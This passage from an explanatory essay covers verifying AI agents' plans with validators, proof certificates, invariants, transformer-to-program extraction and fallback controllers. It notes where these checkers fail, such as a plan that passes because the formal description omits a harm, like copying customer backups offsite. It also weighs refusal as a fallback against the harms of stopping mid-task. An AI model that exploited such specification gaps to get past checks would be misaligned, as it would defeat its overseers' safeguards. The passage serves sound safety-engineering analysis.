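The worked example's 2% miss rate is realistic by this standard, but its 0.1% false-alarm rate is far lower than any of these. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because each safe action in the test would have been dangerous in slightly different circumstances, and many steps in an ordinary plan are easier to clear. If every step of a 22-step plan were as hard as those in the test, and errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would approve about one in 290 safe plans.

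Farag and colleagues also had models write whole plans, in rooms with 12 potential hazards on average. In one set-up, the model then reviewed its plan for hazards and revised it. This raised the share of Gemini 3 Pro's plans that triggered no hazard from 79% to 85%, so about one plan in seven was still unsafe. GPT-5-mini's share of safe plans rose from 61% to 70%, but its share of plans that achieved their goal fell from 80% to 61%. Fewer of its plans were both safe and successful than before the review.

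In 62% of the tasks that Gemini finished unsafely, the only hazards were ones left after the task was done, such as an appliance still on or a cupboard still open. A reviewer looking for a dangerous step won't find one in such a plan, because the fault is a missing step.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors. But a lower error rate would still support only the claim that the plan is unlikely to have a problem.

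### Letting a program check the answer

The alternative is to ask the model for a certificate, a finite object that a simple program can check to confirm that the plan is safe. The model can search for one by any method, including guessing. A correct checker rejects any invalid certificate, so the model's mistakes waste time but don't lead to a false approval.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes how certification works in planning. When the claim is that a plan works, the plan itself is the certificate. A standard plan validator such as VAL goes through the actions in order, checks each one's preconditions, updates the state, and tests the goal at the end. Sarrof and colleagues found that transformers can learn to do this for longer plans in some domains, but a validator needs no training and remains accurate at any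 plan length.

A validator can also check safety if someone defines the dangers. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) presents a benchmark of 12,279 tasks in which each action has a danger condition, a logical test on the current state. A plan is unsafe if it triggers any danger condition. The validator gives the same verdict every time, whereas language models used as judges can give different verdicts on the same plan.

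The claim that no plan exists needs a different certificate, because there is no plan to run. Satisfiability solvers have long faced the same problem, and solvers that enter competitions must now supply a proof whenever they report that a formula is unsatisfiable. Dold and colleagues use a proof system based on inequalities, which can settle the earlier example of two files. Let A be 1 if the first file stays and 0 if it goes, and define B in the same way for the second file. The four rules become:

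1. A + B ≥ 1 (at least one stays)
2. (1 − A) + (1 − B) ≥ 1 (at least one goes)
3. (1 − A) + B ≥ 1 (if A stays, B stays)
4. A + (1 − B) ≥ 1 (if B stays, A stays)

Adding the first and third gives 2B ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 gives B ≥ ½, and since B is a whole number, B ≥ 1. The first and fourth give A ≥ 1 in the same way. Both files therefore stay, which contradicts the second rule. A checker only has to confirm a few additions and one kind of rounding, without listing the combinations.

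With 40 files, a proof of this kind might be short or enormous. The problem is coNP-complete, so unless NP equals coNP, no proof system has short certificates for all true claims that no combination works. If a model fails to find a certificate, the claim may still be true.

### Invariants

A proof about plans of every length usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. Suppose the rule is that the company must never be without a backup. The old backup exists at the start, and the agent has three actions:

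- make a new backup;
- test the new backup, which requires that it exists and marks it as tested;
- delete the old backup, which requires the "tested" mark.

The agent can take these actions in any order and any number of times, so nobody can check all the sequences one by one. The rule itself, "at least one backup exists", fails the check when used as the invariant. It allows a state that can never arise, in which the old backup and the mark are present but the new backup isn't. Deleting the old backup in that state would break the rule.

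A stronger invariant works: "at least one backup exists, and if the mark is present, the new backup exists". It is true at the start. Making a backup preserves it, and so does testing one, since only an existing backup can be tested. Deleting the old backup also preserves it, because deletion requires the mark, which means the new backup exists. These three short checks cover every possible sequence of actions.

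Finding the second half of that invariant takes some insight, which a language model may be able to supply, but checking it takes none. The check also catches a dangerous change to the system. If a developer adds an action that deletes the new backup but leaves the mark in place, the invariant fails for that action, as it should, because the agent could now delete the new backup and then the old one.

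Dold and colleagues use the same method to prove that no plan costs less than some amount B. Their invariant describes pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant holds for the initial state at cost 0.
2. If it holds for a state at cost c and an action is possible there, it holds for the next state at c plus the action's cost.
3. It doesn't hold for any goal state reached at a cost below B.

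If a proof shows that no plan costs less than B, and a validator has confirmed a plan that costs exactly B, that plan is the cheapest. To certify safety, one can ignore costs and make "something forbidden has happened" the goal. A proof that no plan reaches this goal shows that no sequence of actions is unsafe.

### Strong models with strict checkers

As models have improved, pairing them with a validator has produced many more valid plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks, some of which needed hundreds of steps. Each model had one attempt at each task, and the validator VAL discarded every invalid plan. In results that now include models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. The best conventional planner solved 234 with a 30-minute limit per task. GPT-3.5 had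 solved none.

When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. One of GPT-5's valid plans in the study had 1,729 steps. The models used far more computing power than the planners, which often needed only seconds on a single processor.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced no valid plan for 115 tasks, nearly a third of the total. The validator made these failures harmless by identifying the invalid plans, which a user could not otherwise have reliably told from valid ones. However, the failures didn't prove that those tasks had no solution.

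Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing much weaker models. They advise designers to have a validator block impossible actions, which were the most frequent failure in their tests. The most expensive strategies raised costs by up to 20 to 30 times without improving average success. The agent with a critic did not recognise any of the unsolvable tasks.

An AI system can establish that no exception exists, even in a very hard case, if it can write the argument in a form that a program can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP in late 2026. This theorem means that certain families of polynomials have no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. It rules out infinitely many circuits, so no amount of testing could have confirmed it, but the proof is finite,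 so a computer could check it.

### Whether the description matches the world

Unlike a mathematical statement, which is about the objects it defines, a plan is about a real company with a real database. A validator works from a description of that company, so it will approve a dangerous plan if the description omits the harmful effect, as in the earlier case of the compressed logs.

The rules can be wrong as well as the effects. Suppose an engineer formalises "customer data must not leave the company" as a rule about the table of customer records. The rule doesn't cover backups, which contain the same records. A plan that copies a backup to an outside server would pass, and the proof would be correct for the rule as written.

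Benchmarks have the same limitation. The danger conditions in *CAPSafe* cover 41 kinds of hazard, but Farag and colleagues warn that they may omit rare hazards and that the benchmark doesn't certify that a system is ready for use. A validator that checks only those conditions would approve a plan whose only hazard was outside those 41 kinds.

This gap also limits how much confidence a proof can add. If there is a 1% chance that the description omits something that matters, a perfect proof can't by itself justify more than about 99% confidence that the plan is safe. The proof still helps, because people can inspect a description once and reuse it for thousands of plans. They can also test parts of it against the real system, for example by compressing some logs and recording where the data goes. But a language model that writes both the description and the proof can make the same mistake in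 both, and the checker won't detect it.

### Verifying a program taken from the network

Some judgments are hard to hand to a validator because only the trained network can make them. In principle, researchers could extract the network's method as a program and verify the program instead of the network. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, have done the extraction step for small networks.

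A transformer can be rewritten as a program in D-RASP, a relative of C-RASP that keeps softmax averages. The translation is exact if a linear operation can stand in for layer normalization. It follows every path through the layers separately, so the programs are enormous. For a network with four layers of four heads each, trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. Removing every part that had little effect on the output left three lines.

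Among tasks where a network had learned to generalise to longer inputs, the method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the fourteen formal languages. It failed on every network that hadn't learned to generalise. The networks had at most four layers, and each did only one task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, though parts of one might be.

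Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) have done the second half in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*. They translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to Kind 2, a tool that tries to prove a property for every possible input. It can test whether two programs accept exactly the same strings and, if they don't, can return a string on which they differ.

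The earlier network reports an exception only when more than 1% of items are exceptions. Tests on lists of up to 99 items cannot expose this flaw, because a single exception is always more than 1% of such a list. Comparing the network's program with the three-line program for "no exception" could expose it, because the comparison covers lists of every length. The two programs differ on a list of 100 items with one exception, and a successful check would produce such a list.

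No general algorithm exists for the comparison, so the tool can't succeed on every program. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 18 small languages with a 300-second limit. In one experiment, the tool had to find a program smaller than a given one and prove the two equivalent. It succeeded for 15 of the languages.

Joining the two halves wouldn't yet certify a network. Jiang and colleagues learned their programs from examples, not from transformers, and only some D-RASP programs have C-RASP equivalents. More seriously, Huang and colleagues count an extracted program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs. If lone exceptions are rarer than one input in ten, the program could differ from the network on all of them and still qualify, so a proof about the program wouldn't show how the network handles the cases that matter most.

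If a verified program is available, it is simpler to run that program instead of the network. Extraction is most useful for judgments that nobody knows how to program, but those are also the hardest to state as properties to verify.

### Keeping a safe action available

Some designers avoid the hardest judgment, which is whether any safe action remains at each moment, by making sure that one always does. A complex system normally chooses the actions, and a simple one, called a fallback or backup controller, takes over if the next action would make the safe fallback unavailable.

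The earlier vehicle needs v²/2 units to stop from speed v. Say it is travelling at speed 10 and is 60 units from the wall. If it holds its speed for another second, it will be 50 units from the wall and need exactly 50 to stop, so the checker allows this. If it accelerates to speed 11 during that second, it will be 49.5 units away and need 60.5, so the checker rejects this and the vehicle brakes.

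The checker examines only one possible future, in which the vehicle takes the proposed action and then brakes until it stops. "Braking still works" is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and that both braking and every allowed action preserve it. The engineers prove this once, before the vehicle moves. Because the checker only considers braking, it will refuse some safe actions, such as accelerating towards a gap beside the wall.

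The database agent could have a similar fallback. The company reserves some disk space and gives the agent a switch that makes the database read-only. The agent may take an action only if it will leave enough space to use the switch safely. That way, the agent never has to choose the least bad of several forbidden options. The switch must work without the components that are likely to fail, and nobody else may use the reserved space.

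For a chatbot, the obvious fallback is to refuse. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies on this for its firmest rules, the hard constraints. These forbid Claude to do certain things, such as helping to create biological weapons, but don't require it to stop others from doing them. Refusing therefore always satisfies all the hard constraints at once, but it can conflict with the constitution's other values, and the constitution treats excessive caution as a real drawback.

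If every rule is a prohibition, a safe action always exists, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule. Adding a single duty to act can remove that guarantee. If the database agent must also keep accepting new orders, switching to read-only breaks a rule, and there may again be no safe action left.

Inaction can do harm whether or not the rules mention it. A hospital database that stops accepting entries may endanger patients. Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. If an agent moves records by deleting them from one server before writing them to another, stopping between the two steps loses the records.

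Defenders of refusal can reply that its harms are usually easier to foresee, and that people can prepare for a system that sometimes stops. This is more convincing for a chatbot that declines to answer a question than for an agent in the middle of a job. Agents have to be designed with stopping in mind. In the records example, the agent should write the copy, verify it, and only then delete the original, so that it can stop at any point without losing data. For the hospital, read-only mode may be the wrong fallback, and staff might need a second database that can take over. Before any proof, someone has to judge which interruptions the hospital's patients can tolerate.
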